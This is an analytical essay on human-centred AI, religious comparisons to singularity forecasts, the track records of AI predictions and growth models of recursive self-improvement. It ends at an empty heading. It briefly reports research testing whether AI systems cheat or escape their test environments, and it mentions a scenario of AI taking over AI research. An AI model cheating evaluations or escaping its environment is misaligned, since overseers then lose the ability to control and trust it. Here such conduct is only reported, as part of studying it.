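Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, thinks "human-centred" adds little to "AI". In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025), she defines AI as any relationship in which a machine appears to take over some human mental work, however small. Abacuses, alarm clocks and chatbots all qualify. They all depend on people, including users, programmers and the poorly paid workers who refine a chatbot's answers. On her account, all AI is therefore necessarily centred on humans.

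Guest prefers to ask how the relationship between people and machines affects people's abilities. It may enhance those abilities, replace some human work without harming them, or displace them, so that people lose a skill or never acquire it. The effect depends on the user as well as the machine. A calculator does little harm to an adult who knows arithmetic, but a child who uses one instead of learning to add lacks that skill.

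The definition is too broad to distinguish a chatbot from an alarm clock, but the question about skills is a good one, and most experiments on human–AI teams are too short to answer it. Guest goes too far in classing language models, image generators and chatbots as harmful displacement in every case. By the reasoning about calculators, a pupil who has a model write her essay differs from an experienced author who asks it to find holes in an argument. Guest also rejects benchmarks as meaningful evidence of human-likeness. That may be right, but a benchmark can still help a patient judge whether a diagnosis is correct, whether or not the AI thinks like a doctor.

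Shneiderman's framework is vague enough that people who accept it can disagree about where a product belongs. He cites spell-checking as automation that preserves the user's control, but *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* puts a word processor with a spell-checker in the corner with little automation and little control. Shneiderman called for objective measures of automation and control. Without them, a company can claim that almost any product gives users a high level of control.

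Other critics say the approach pays too much attention to humans. Gorichanaz reports the complaint that it neglects the planet and other species, and serves short-term desires instead of people's long-term good. In a 2024 critique that draws on Michel Foucault, the philosopher Mark Ryan questions the idea of "the human" as a guide for AI and the assumption that more human control will make AI less biased.

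Don Norman, one of the field's best-known writers, responded to such criticism with "humanity-centred" design, which asks designers to consider whole ecosystems and the distant future, and to work with the communities they affect. Gorichanaz likes the intention but sees a risk of hubris. Designers cannot consult plants or people who don't yet exist, so somebody has to speak for them and will probably misjudge their interests. Designing for all of humanity also fits badly with Norman's own preference for local solutions. Gorichanaz recommends small, local improvements instead. This approach is sensible for a town square but harder to apply to a language model used worldwide.

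Some designers want AI to reflect several religious and cultural views of intelligence, so that no single view becomes the default for everyone. Their point also applies to Shneiderman's rule that a computer is a tool and never a partner. That rule may seem obvious in Maryland, where he works, but it would be less obvious to the Shinto priests who held rituals for factory robots.

In *Bringing Religious Values Into Design* (2025, updated 2026), Conwill, Levis Scheirer and colleagues investigated how well engineers can design for beliefs they don't share. They interviewed eight software engineers with little religious affiliation and eight theologians who specialise in Catholic social teaching. Each person received six principles, such as solidarity and care for creation, and chose features of social media and AI systems that expressed them. The two groups often gave similar answers. Where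 they differed, the theologians understood the principles more broadly, but the engineers had not misunderstood them.

The result is encouraging, though the task was easier than real design because participants chose from a list that researchers had drawn up with Catholic teaching in mind, and nobody had to reconcile two religions that disagreed. Conwill and colleagues cite earlier work in which Western and Islamic interpretations of the same value led to very different designs. AI companies have begun to consult more widely. Anthropic and OpenAI took part in a meeting with Hindu, Sikh, Baha'i, Greek Orthodox and Latter-day Saint leaders to look for universal ethical standards. Those who want several views of intelligence, however, are asking for something somewhat different from universal standards.

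### Human-centred language in the laboratories

In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced that the company would pursue "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always serves people and stays within limits. IBTimes UK reports that Microsoft's new superintelligence team would focus on defined fields such as medicine rather than a vague general intelligence. This focus partly answers Gebru and Torres's objection that nobody can test a system with no particular purpose. Microsoft still uses the word "superintelligence", however, which earlier human-centred designers probably would not have chosen for a tool.

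Microsoft's practice is less clearly human-centred than its language. A Korean news report, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (Park, 2026), quotes the company describing MAI-DxO as helping medical staff through a diagnosis step by step. But Microsoft titled its announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence*, and the *Science* study tested the system against doctors. In the next study, at a Boston hospital, patients are to talk to MAI-DxO while researchers compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. This is a good way to test whether AI can replace a doctor's judgement, but to test whether it helps doctors, Microsoft would also need a group of doctors who use it.

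OpenAI adopted similar language on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, now has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness, which means that models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of it. OpenAI also retired much of its detailed guidance on style, because it thinks more capable models need judgement in situations that instructions don't cover.

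Any account of human-centred design could include human agency, but Shneiderman would give people control through displays, reversible actions and inspectable records, whereas OpenAI relies partly on the model to infer what they want. That makes the model closer to the teammate he warned against. This reliance may be unavoidable when an agent works for hours on a loosely worded request, since nobody can write an instruction for every decision it will face. The user then depends on the model to interpret their intentions correctly, and needs some way to notice when it hasn't.

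The Model Spec also places its values within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. A user can tell the model what to do within them, but cannot change them.

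## Whether resemblance to religion makes a forecast less likely

People who compare belief in the singularity to religion usually mean the comparison as a reason to doubt the belief. They may be arguing that the belief comes from religion (the origin argument), that people hold it because they are afraid of dying (the motive argument), or that predictions of this kind have always failed (the track-record argument).

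Writers often don't distinguish between these three arguments. Just Tech's essay on the AI apocalypse lists the features that AI warnings share with older prophecies, and concludes that the warnings should matter less to policy and are more interesting as an expression of ancient anxieties. Whether that conclusion follows depends on which of the three the essay relies on.

### Origins and motives

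The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging whether a claim is true by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are a poor guide to chemistry, but other chemists confirmed that benzene has a ring. Similarly, even if Geraci is right that Kurzweil took the shape of his story from Jewish and Christian apocalypses, machines may still surpass people by 2045.

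The origin of a belief matters when a person has no other reason to hold it. Someone who reads the time from a clock loses her reason for thinking it is three o'clock when she learns that the clock has stopped, although it may still be three o'clock. Moynihan uses the phrase "genealogical undermining" for attempts to discredit an idea by showing that something other than reason produced it. He thinks the religious echoes in talk about AI should make people careful about how they frame the risks, but do not show that the risks are unreal. This seems right. Learning the history of the idea that AI will settle every human disagreement should shake a believer's confidence, because she may have little to go on except an inherited hope, but someone who expects AI to speed up AI research can point to what AI systems are doing in laboratories.

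The motive argument appears in *Future of AI 5* (2016), a post on a machine-learning researcher's blog. The post says that people without religious faith have to come to terms with death, and suggests that some of them may have turned to the singularity instead. This commits the same fallacy if it goes no further, because a patient who longs for a cure may still get one. It also fits only some believers. Yudkowsky expects superintelligence to kill everyone, so fear of death gives him a reason to disbelieve in it. But wishes can distort people's judgement, and whether they distort forecasts of AI can be tested, because the effect should show in the dates people choose.

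The track-record argument is based on how often similar claims have turned out to be true, so it doesn't commit the genetic fallacy. An insurer reasons the same way when it charges a young driver more because of other young drivers' accidents. The insurer may be wrong about a particular driver, but the method is sound. The difficulty is deciding which claims are similar.

### Cegłowski's inside and outside views

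The web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave the best-known version of the argument that resembling religion makes a forecast less likely in a talk in Zagreb in October 2016. He published the text on Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016), and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* still recommended it ten years later.

Cegłowski asks his audience to imagine that visitors in strange robes come to the door and say a UFO will arrive in two years. The inside view means questioning them and weighing their answers, while the outside view means ignoring what they say and noticing that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison. He thinks the outside view gives good reason to suspect a cult, even if the visitors win the argument.

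In "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People", Maciej Cegłowski examines both the arguments for superintelligence and the belief's resemblance to religion. He doubts that greater intelligence always brings greater power, arguing that Stephen Hawking could not have persuaded a cat to get into a carrier. He also doubts that every intelligent being wants to improve itself, because the smartest person he ever met spent his time playing *World of Warcraft*. He calls the belief "Religion 2.0" because its followers imagine building a being with God's powers, feel that they must act at once, and need money. He also counts four ways in which superintelligence is supposed to make people immortal.

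Cegłowski trusts the outside view because he thinks clever people can argue others into almost anything. He borrows the phrase "epistemic learned helplessness" from the blogger Scott Alexander, who used to read cranks' rewritings of history and believe them, then read the rebuttals and believe those. Since the cranks contradicted one another, Alexander concluded that his feeling of being convinced was little evidence that a claim was true. Cegłowski had similar experiences listening to a radio show about UFOs while driving home at night through the Vermont forests.

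In *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, accepts that an idea's strangeness is evidence against it, but only until a listener has heard the arguments. Suppose two people both look like cranks. One expects UFOs to land in Greenland within a century and can't say why, while the other gives good reasons for expecting human-level AI in that time. According to MIRI, a listener who has heard them both no longer needs to give much weight to how either of them looked.

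MIRI assumes that listeners can tell good arguments from bad ones, and Cegłowski denies that they reliably can. Both can be right about different people. Someone who can't assess a technical argument should still consider who is making it, especially whether that person's earlier predictions came true.

Cegłowski's own opening example supports the inside view. In 1945, physicists preparing to test the atomic bomb wondered whether it might set the atmosphere on fire. They calculated the risk and found an adequate margin of safety, rather than dismissing it because people had always feared the end of the world and had always been wrong. Cegłowski says they could rely on the calculation because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well, but he thinks our understanding of the mind is at about the stage of seventeenth-century alchemy. If he is right, nobody can do the equivalent calculation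 for AI, which makes the outcome more uncertain but does not show that it will be harmless.

Several of his outside arguments are about the effects of the belief, not its truth. He complained about rich men who think they are Batman, and about programmers who neglect poverty in California because they think they are saving trillions of future beings. These may be good reasons to keep believers away from power, even if the believers are right about AI. He also called AI risk "completely inaccessible to experiment", given the technology of the time. This was largely fair in 2016, but researchers now test how AI systems behave when they have a chance to cheat or escape their test environments.

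### The arithmetic of failed prophecies

Briggs (2022), in *The AI messiah*, made the track-record argument to his fellow effective altruists. He imagined a man who says that God is coming, perhaps in 200 years or in 20, and that people will have heaven on earth if they prepare properly but will all die, or worse, if they don't. Briggs argued that most cases for spending heavily on AI safety have this form. Humanity has heard many such claims and all have been wrong so far, so he gave them a weight very close to zero.

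Laplace's rule of succession gives one estimate of how close to zero the probability should be. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule puts the chance of its happening in the next trial at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The rule follows from assuming at the start that every underlying frequency between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Just Tech mentions a list of more than 200 occasions on which a prominent person announced the end of the world. For 200 failures and no successes, the rule gives 1/202, or about 0.5%, and it never gives zero, however many failures there are.

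That is the probability before anyone looks at the evidence for a particular forecast. If this evidence is 100 times more likely to turn up when the forecast is true than when it is false, Bayes's theorem multiplies the odds by 100. Odds of 1 to 201 become 100 to 201, a probability of about 33%. A second, independent piece of evidence that was ten times more likely if the forecast was true would raise this to 83%. So a person can accept everything Briggs says about the record and still take AI very seriously.

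Most replies to Briggs attacked his reference class, the set of past cases he compared the new claim to. One reader offered other cases: a physicist in 1942 who warns that atomic weapons are coming, a doctor in January 2020 who wants to lock down a province, and an Aztec scout in 1519 who reports strangers in enormous boats. The Aztecs' priests had a terrible record as forecasters, but the strangers destroyed the empire. The same reader doubted that there had been many independent predictions of a messiah, because so many come from Christianity and Judaism. Another reader asked what people should think if anyone could pray to the approaching god and get results, if companies had made billions from industrial prayer, and if the prayers worked better every year.

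As an example of the second doubt, if the 200 prophecies came from only ten independent movements, there would be ten failures to count instead of 200.

Earlier forecasts of AI itself are another possible reference class. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found 15 whose dates had already passed.

Defenders of the timing claim would rather compare it with forecasts based on measured trends. Moore's law is the famous success, but no one has a list of such forecasts that includes the forgotten failures. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, offers a rough substitute. Each edition ends with about ten checkable predictions for the following year, and the next edition grades them. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the report counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong.

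| Reference class | Successes | Probability before the evidence | Probability after evidence 100 times likelier if the forecast is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophecies of the end of the world | 0 of 200 | 0.5% | 33% |
| The same prophecies, counted as ten movements | 0 of 10 | 8% | 90% |
| Earlier dates for human-level AI | 0 of 15 | 6% | 86% |
| One-year forecasts about AI | 33 of 69 | 48% | 99% |

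The evidence is equally strong in every row, but the answer ranges from 33% to 99%, mostly because of the choice of reference class. Laplace's rule does not determine which class to use.

The bottom row overstates the forecast's odds, because predicting next year is much easier than predicting the next twenty. A forecaster could also count the same evidence twice. If she puts superintelligence among measured trends because AI's abilities have been rising steadily, she can't then multiply the odds by 100 for the same reason. Trends also stop. The philosopher Luciano Floridi likes to cite a joke from *The Economist*, which noted that the average turkey had grown from 13 pounds in 1929 to more than 30, and calculated that turkeys would be as big as people within 150 years.

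The other rows are unfair in the opposite direction. A list of dates for human extinction can contain only failures, because nobody would be left to record a success. A list of promises of paradise doesn't have this limit, since people would presumably notice if one came true. The 15 failed dates for human-level AI all concern a single event, and every date set too early for it fails, even if the event is coming.

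In 2012, for example, Armstrong and Sotala treated the age of the Riemann hypothesis as a hint that nobody was about to prove it. Mathematicians had then been trying for 153 years. If each year counts as a trial, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 154/168 that the next 14 years will also pass without a proof, and so about an 8% chance of a proof in that time. The proof came in November 2026. This doesn't refute the rule, since events with a probability of 8% do happen. But by the autumn of 2026, someone who had watched AI solve other long-standing problems would have had good reason to put the probability well above 8%, a reason she could not have found in the 153-year record.

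A better way to choose a reference class is to ask why the earlier forecasts failed. Prophets failed because scripture and visions gave them no information about the date. A forecast that starts from measurements of AI systems doesn't share this defect. Early AI researchers failed because they underestimated how hard the problem was, and their successors could easily do the same. The early researchers' 15 failed forecasts are therefore a better guide to the timing claim than 200 prophecies are.

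The prophecies are more relevant to the transformation claim. Kurzweil's hope of bringing back his father fits Briggs's class of prophecies far more clearly than Aaronson's remark that nobody will need him to prove a theorem again. Once a sceptic has classed a belief with prophecies, however, further resemblances add little evidence, because urgency, immortality and a godlike being tend to appear together.

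Briggs later made a similar distinction. He was still convinced that messianic claims about AI were very likely wrong, but said that people should not become complacent about AI as a result.

### Convenient dates

Floridi (2015), in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, describes two rival churches. Singularitarians believe that superintelligence is coming, and AItheists believe that a real thinking machine is impossible. Floridi rejects both because he considers such a machine logically possible but "utterly implausible". Ten years before O'Sullivan, he made the same complaint about convenient timing, accusing Singularitarians of preferring dates so distant that the forecaster won't be around when the forecast proves wrong. Floridi (2022), in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, adds that Kurzweil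 chose 2029 because it falls after his eightieth birthday.

Other critics suspect forecasters of the opposite, choosing dates just before they expect to die so that the technology will arrive in time to save them. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* recounts how Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected public predictions of uploading and found that each forecaster expected it at about his or her own seventieth birthday. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, turned her observation into a law. Kurzweil would be 81 at his predicted date and might or might not live to see it, so his forecast fits either accusation. The two motives should otherwise produce different dates, so a critic who accepts whichever one fits a given forecaster explains very little.

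Armstrong and Sotala tested the Maes–Garreau law, the claim that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, on 55 predictions of human-level AI for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates were spread evenly over the sixty years around the expected deaths, about 17% would fall in that window by chance. AI Impacts used a version of the same data to compare forecasters' ages with how long they expected to wait for AI. If the law were true, older people should expect a much shorter wait than younger people, but the correlation was −0.017, which is close to zero.

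These results count against wishful thinking as a major influence on forecasts of human-level AI. They don't rule it out for forecasts of uploading, which would save people from death more directly. Maes's survey was about uploading, but according to Kelly nobody kept the data. AI Impacts suggests also testing whether people who expect AI to be good for society expect it sooner.

Floridi's version of the charge has better support. *AI timeline predictions* describes a stereotype in which experts put any new technology 20 to 30 years away, get credit for thinking about it, and are "safely retired" by the time it fails to appear. Armstrong and Sotala instead found a cluster at 15 to 25 years, with 34% of experts' predictions and 39% of non-experts' in roughly that range. They concluded that experts were probably guessing the same way as everybody else.

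That comparison was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column Armstrong and Sotala had used to identify experts recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good appeared in both groups. Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by who had made them. Of the predictions by people working specifically on human-level AI, 54% were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else.

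The cluster of dates therefore remains after the correction, at least among the enthusiasts. But it doesn't show that they chose their dates for convenience. People who think human-level AI is a century away seldom make a career of building it, so those who do will tend to give nearer dates, however honest they are. Somebody who thinks a problem is hard but solvable would also be likely to give a date 15 to 25 years away.

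Floridi also calls the belief "irrefutable", like all faiths. But in 2015 he offered to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program passed the Turing test in an annual competition by July 2018. He won, and he could hardly have made the bet unless evidence could count for or against the belief.

Floridi's own position is harder to test. In 2022 he wrote that smart machines have the intelligence of an abacus, "i.e., zero", even though they would do more and more things better than people. On this view, a machine could prove every open conjecture in mathematics and still have no intelligence. Floridi may be right if he means that the machine would understand nothing. But people who expect such a machine soon are mostly predicting what it will do, so in that case his claim is not an objection to their forecast.

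### How dated predictions have turned out

Kurzweil has made more predictions with specific dates than anyone else in this dispute. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that he says he began studying rates of technological change because so many businesses build what they intended but bring it to market at the wrong time. It is therefore fair to judge him on the accuracy of his dates.

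*Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) describes how 34 volunteers marked 105 predictions for 2019 that Kurzweil had published twenty years earlier. Most of the volunteers marked every prediction, and as a group they judged more than half to be strongly wrong. An earlier audit of his predictions for 2009 had found roughly equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, which the organiser considered pretty good for forecasts ten years ahead.

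The comparison between the two years matters more than either score. The longer forecasts did considerably worse than the shorter ones. If technology follows a smooth exponential law, as Kurzweil holds, one might expect the opposite, because the trend has more time to outweigh accidents over a longer period.

The scores also depend on how strictly people mark. Many of Kurzweil's predictions combine several statements, and when one reader rescored some of them, requiring every part to be basically right, the success rate was 10 to 20% instead of over 50%. Such an audit also treats all predictions alike, but Kurzweil's mistaken prediction that keyboards would be rare by 2019 is little evidence about whether machines can reason. His date for human-level AI is still three years away, but his record is a good reason to distrust his dates, especially distant ones such as 2045. It is a weaker reason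 to reject the timing claim, which other people now defend without using his charts.

Some more recent forecasts can already be partly checked. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, an AI researcher and investor, published the essay "Situational Awareness", which predicted AI at the level of human experts by 2027. A scorecard with the same title, *Situational Awareness* (2026), graded eight of the essay's main predictions in mid-2026. Three were on track: the growth in AI's abilities, the pace of scaling, and spending on infrastructure. One, that openly available models would fade, was clearly wrong, since they had stayed a few months behind the leaders. Two were still open, including the prediction for 2027, and it was too early to grade the other two.

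Another evaluation, *How did Leo do?*, found that his clearest miss was his revenue forecast. He had expected an AI company to reach annualized revenue of $100 billion by mid-2026, but in March the best figure was $60 billion. A commenter replied that being wrong by less than a factor of two, with months still to go, did not seem so bad.

This is a much better record than any prophet's, but two of the three successful predictions were about what companies would put into AI. A forecaster can be right about how much companies will spend and still be wrong about what the spending will produce.

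A scenario is harder to grade than a list of predictions. "AI 2027", which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a chain of events over several years. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true exactly, so almost any scenario would fail if graded as strictly as that reader graded Kurzweil. It makes more sense to check whether AI is advancing at about the pace the story requires. The scenario's most important events, in which AI takes over AI research and then becomes superintelligent, fall in 2027, so no one can grade them yet.

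### Changing the date

Unlike a creed, a forecast can change with the evidence. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* warns of what it calls the Kurzweil-style reaction, interpreting events in whatever way allows one to have been right. If AI stalled, for example, believers could say that safety measures had held it back.

Changing a forecast's date does not answer this criticism, because prophets also change their dates. William Miller, a preacher from the burned-over district of New York, expected Christ to return by March 1844. When that did not happen, his followers settled on 22 October. After that date also passed, some decided that it had been correct, but that Christ had entered a sanctuary in heaven, an event nobody on earth could observe.

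Moravec also moved his date for human-level AI, from 2010 to 2040, but he did so about twelve years before 2010, whereas Miller's followers waited until their date had passed. Kurzweil has kept 2029 for two decades. He might be stubborn, or he might have seen no reason to change it. A statement, made in advance, of what would change his mind would settle the matter.

Some forecasters have said what would count against their forecasts. Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived after 2030, so its absence in 2031 would count against him. The scorecard for Aschenbrenner's essay lists what evidence would reverse each of its verdicts. Sceptics can do the same, and need to just as much. Floridi complains that AItheists name something computers can never do, then replace this "conveniently movable target" whenever a computer does it.

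Believers, too, can change what counts as a singularity, and several of them now say that it has already come. Miller's followers kept their predicted date by changing what was supposed to happen on it. If "singularity" comes to mean whatever AI has done by the time someone uses the word, nobody who predicted one can be wrong. Aaronson's test partly guards against this because it relies on what he would have called a singularity twenty years ago, but it would be stronger if he had written down his answer then.

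## Technical objections to runaway improvement

Good's intelligence explosion requires a machine that can improve its own design, and improvements that keep coming fast enough and for long enough to far surpass human abilities. Few technical critics in 2026 deny that AI can help build better AI. Most argue that something will slow the process, but they disagree about whether it will be the software, the chips, the growing difficulty of research or the people who have to put the results to use.

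### Software that breaks before it bends

In 2000, Lanier doubted that software was improving along with hardware. If anything, he saw a "reverse Moore's Law", in which programs became slower and more bloated until they had used up the gains in hardware.

Lanier's example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them. Around 1990 it took an hour. Ten years later, on a far faster laptop, it took all night. One reason is that many programs take much more than twice as long to handle twice as much data. Another is that the capacity of hard disks had grown faster than the speed of their connections, so the processor had to wait for data. Large programs also collect old code that different people wrote for different purposes, and small mismatches between the pieces can stop the whole program, a problem Lanier called brittleness.

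Some of Lanier's colleagues hoped that a neural network would eventually grow large enough to rewrite the operating system it ran on. He answered that in every known case, a layer of a system that can change quickly can't change very much. Germs soon adapt to a new drug, but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

He thought that, if the forecasts had any credibility, the most important question about humanity's future was whether software is unwieldy by nature or only because people write it badly. His pessimism has turned out to be wrong, at least for AI. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to AI's progress in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than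 most outside estimates. Neural networks have also proved less brittle than hand-written code, as Kurzweil expected. Ordinary programs may be as bloated as ever, and AI models run on a good deal of old code, but this has not stopped the models from improving.

The argument from the slow disk connection is stronger than the argument from brittleness. When one part of a system speeds up, the parts that don't will limit the speed of the whole, and later critics have applied this point to AI research itself.

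### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and later set up a brain research institute, wrote "The Singularity Isn't Near" with the computer scientist Mark Greaves in 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that the software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these would succeed by 2045.

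Allen and Greaves expected a "complexity brake" to slow scientific progress. As researchers learn more about a natural system, they find more special cases and need more specialised theories to describe them, so understanding slows down instead of accelerating. Faster computers don't remove this difficulty. Allen and Greaves also thought the AI programs of their day were too narrow and brittle to grow into general intelligence.

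Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, argued that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen supposed, because its design has to fit in the genome. After compression, the genome holds about 50 million bytes of information, and about half of that concerns the brain. On software, he cited a planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

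The planning problem is good evidence against the view that software never improves, though it is a single example. The argument about the genome is weaker. The genome's size is a poor guide to how hard the brain is to understand, because a short set of instructions can produce behaviour that takes scientists centuries to work out.

Lincoln Cannon, the Mormon transhumanist, gave a better reply in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), pointing out that people can scan and simulate a system without understanding it. He was thinking of brains, but engineers have since built language models by training them on text, with little understanding of how brains work or what happens inside the models. Allen and Greaves had assumed that the science must come first, which turned out not to be true of AI. Their argument is still a serious objection to uploading, which would require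 a detailed working model of a particular person's brain.

### A model of the feedback loop

AI research could also slow down, because researchers make the easy improvements early and each later one may take more work. Growth economists have a simple way to analyze whether AI that does its own research could more than offset this difficulty.

Let *A* be the level of AI software, meaning the amount of research that a fixed set of chips can do when running it. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips do twice as much research. Let *K* be the total research effort to date. The model assumes that

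A = K^r

where *r* is the returns to research, or how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the effort makes the software four times as good. If *r* is 0.5, the effort has to quadruple before the software doubles.

The feedback comes from letting AI supply all the effort, so that effort accumulates at a rate equal to the level of the software:

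dK/dt = A

To double *A*, the AI must multiply *K* by 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before it. But the AI doing the work is now twice as productive, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before. The table shows the resulting times when the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Second doubling | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
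|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 24 months | more than 1,000 years |
| 1 | the same | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 10.7 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 8.5 months | 3.3 years |

When *r* is below 1, AI that does all its own research keeps improving, but more and more slowly unless it gets more chips. When *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. With *r* = 2, the doublings take 12 months, 8.5 months, 6 months and so on. Their total never passes 41 months, so the model, taken literally, predicts infinitely good software by then.

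Few people, if any, believe that improvement would actually reach infinity, as the model implies. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) explained that he uses "singularity" to mean the event horizon around a black hole, past which it is hard to see, and not a point of infinity. The model would fail well before infinity. With *r* = 2, the tenth doubling takes about 16 days, and a large training run can take longer. Any given chip also presumably has a best possible program, and improvements must become harder to find as software approaches it.

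A shortage of chips could slow the process much earlier, because researchers need chips to test ideas as well as to run AI. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, doubling the AI labour without adding chips speeds research up by only 46%. If research effort in the growth model behaves this way, *r* has to exceed about 1.8, rather than 1, for each doubling to take less time than the last. Even at *r* = 2, each doubling would take 0.97 times as long as the one before, which is close to steady growth.

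Estimates of *r* vary widely. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. At 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, and at 3.6 it takes only 0.6 times as long. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, had earlier estimated about 0.8 for a leading chess program and about 1.4 for computer vision.

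These figures are uncertain partly because nobody has reliably measured the total effort that has gone into AI software. Companies also bought more chips each year while they hired more researchers, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. An estimate from a period when both were growing may be too high for a period when only AI labour grows. The evidence so far is consistent with an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, but doesn't show that one is likely.

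### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

The philosopher David Thorstad made the most thorough recent case against the self-improvement claim in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence. But he rejects the prediction that self-improving machines will then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, because that requires very fast growth to continue for a long time.

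Fast growth often stops. World population grew so quickly for much of the twentieth century that a famous model published in 1960 projected it would reach infinity in 2026. The population that year was a little over eight billion, and Thorstad cites a projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

One of Thorstad's five grounds for doubt is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Like the record of failed prophecies, this principle only sets the starting odds. A reader in late 2026 can adjust them using evidence Thorstad didn't have about how much AI is speeding up work at a leading laboratory.

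**Ideas get harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily fooled fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18, and companies kept Moore's law going only by spending far more. Thorstad argues that AI researchers wouldn't change this, because the difficulty lies in the problems, not the researchers.

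Thorstad is right about that, but his best-known example doesn't support his conclusion. In those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings. If effort grew at a steady rate, each doubling of it produced about five doublings of transistors, so *r* was about 5. Chip research became much harder, but its returns were still far above the level an explosion needs. There was no explosion because chips could not do the research or build the factories. Diminishing returns therefore stop a runaway process only if they are steep enough, and Thorstad doesn't estimate how steep they are for AI software.

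Thorstad argues that bottlenecks can limit improvement. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster. He takes this example from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues. He adds that better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and that nobody will quickly make all of these thousands of times more efficient.

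This objection is strong against predictions of an intelligence explosion within days or weeks, but weaker against predictions of one over a few years. If AI research became ten times faster and then stayed at that speed, researchers would still make a decade's progress in a year.

Thorstad infers that AI will run into physical and financial limits similar to those on improving computer chips. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, pushing more energy through a circuit overheats it, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. But companies can also get more computing power by buying more chips, and they have. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

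Growth has therefore slowed, but the limits have not stopped it. The industry spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year to achieve a doubling every nine months. If software began to double every few weeks, the supply of chips could not keep up. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

**Adding computing power produces smaller and smaller gains in intelligence.** Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved at most linearly. He also notes that the best chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent over that period.

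That number is absurd, which is a good argument against inferring intelligence from chip performance. The straight lines are less convincing, because they depend on the choice of scale. In chess, a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means about a hundred to one. A program that gains Elo points at a steady rate therefore improves its odds against its older self exponentially. Whether intelligence has a natural scale is a philosophical question, but without one, neither critics nor believers can show whether it is growing slowly or quickly.

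### Chalmers and Bostrom under the same objections

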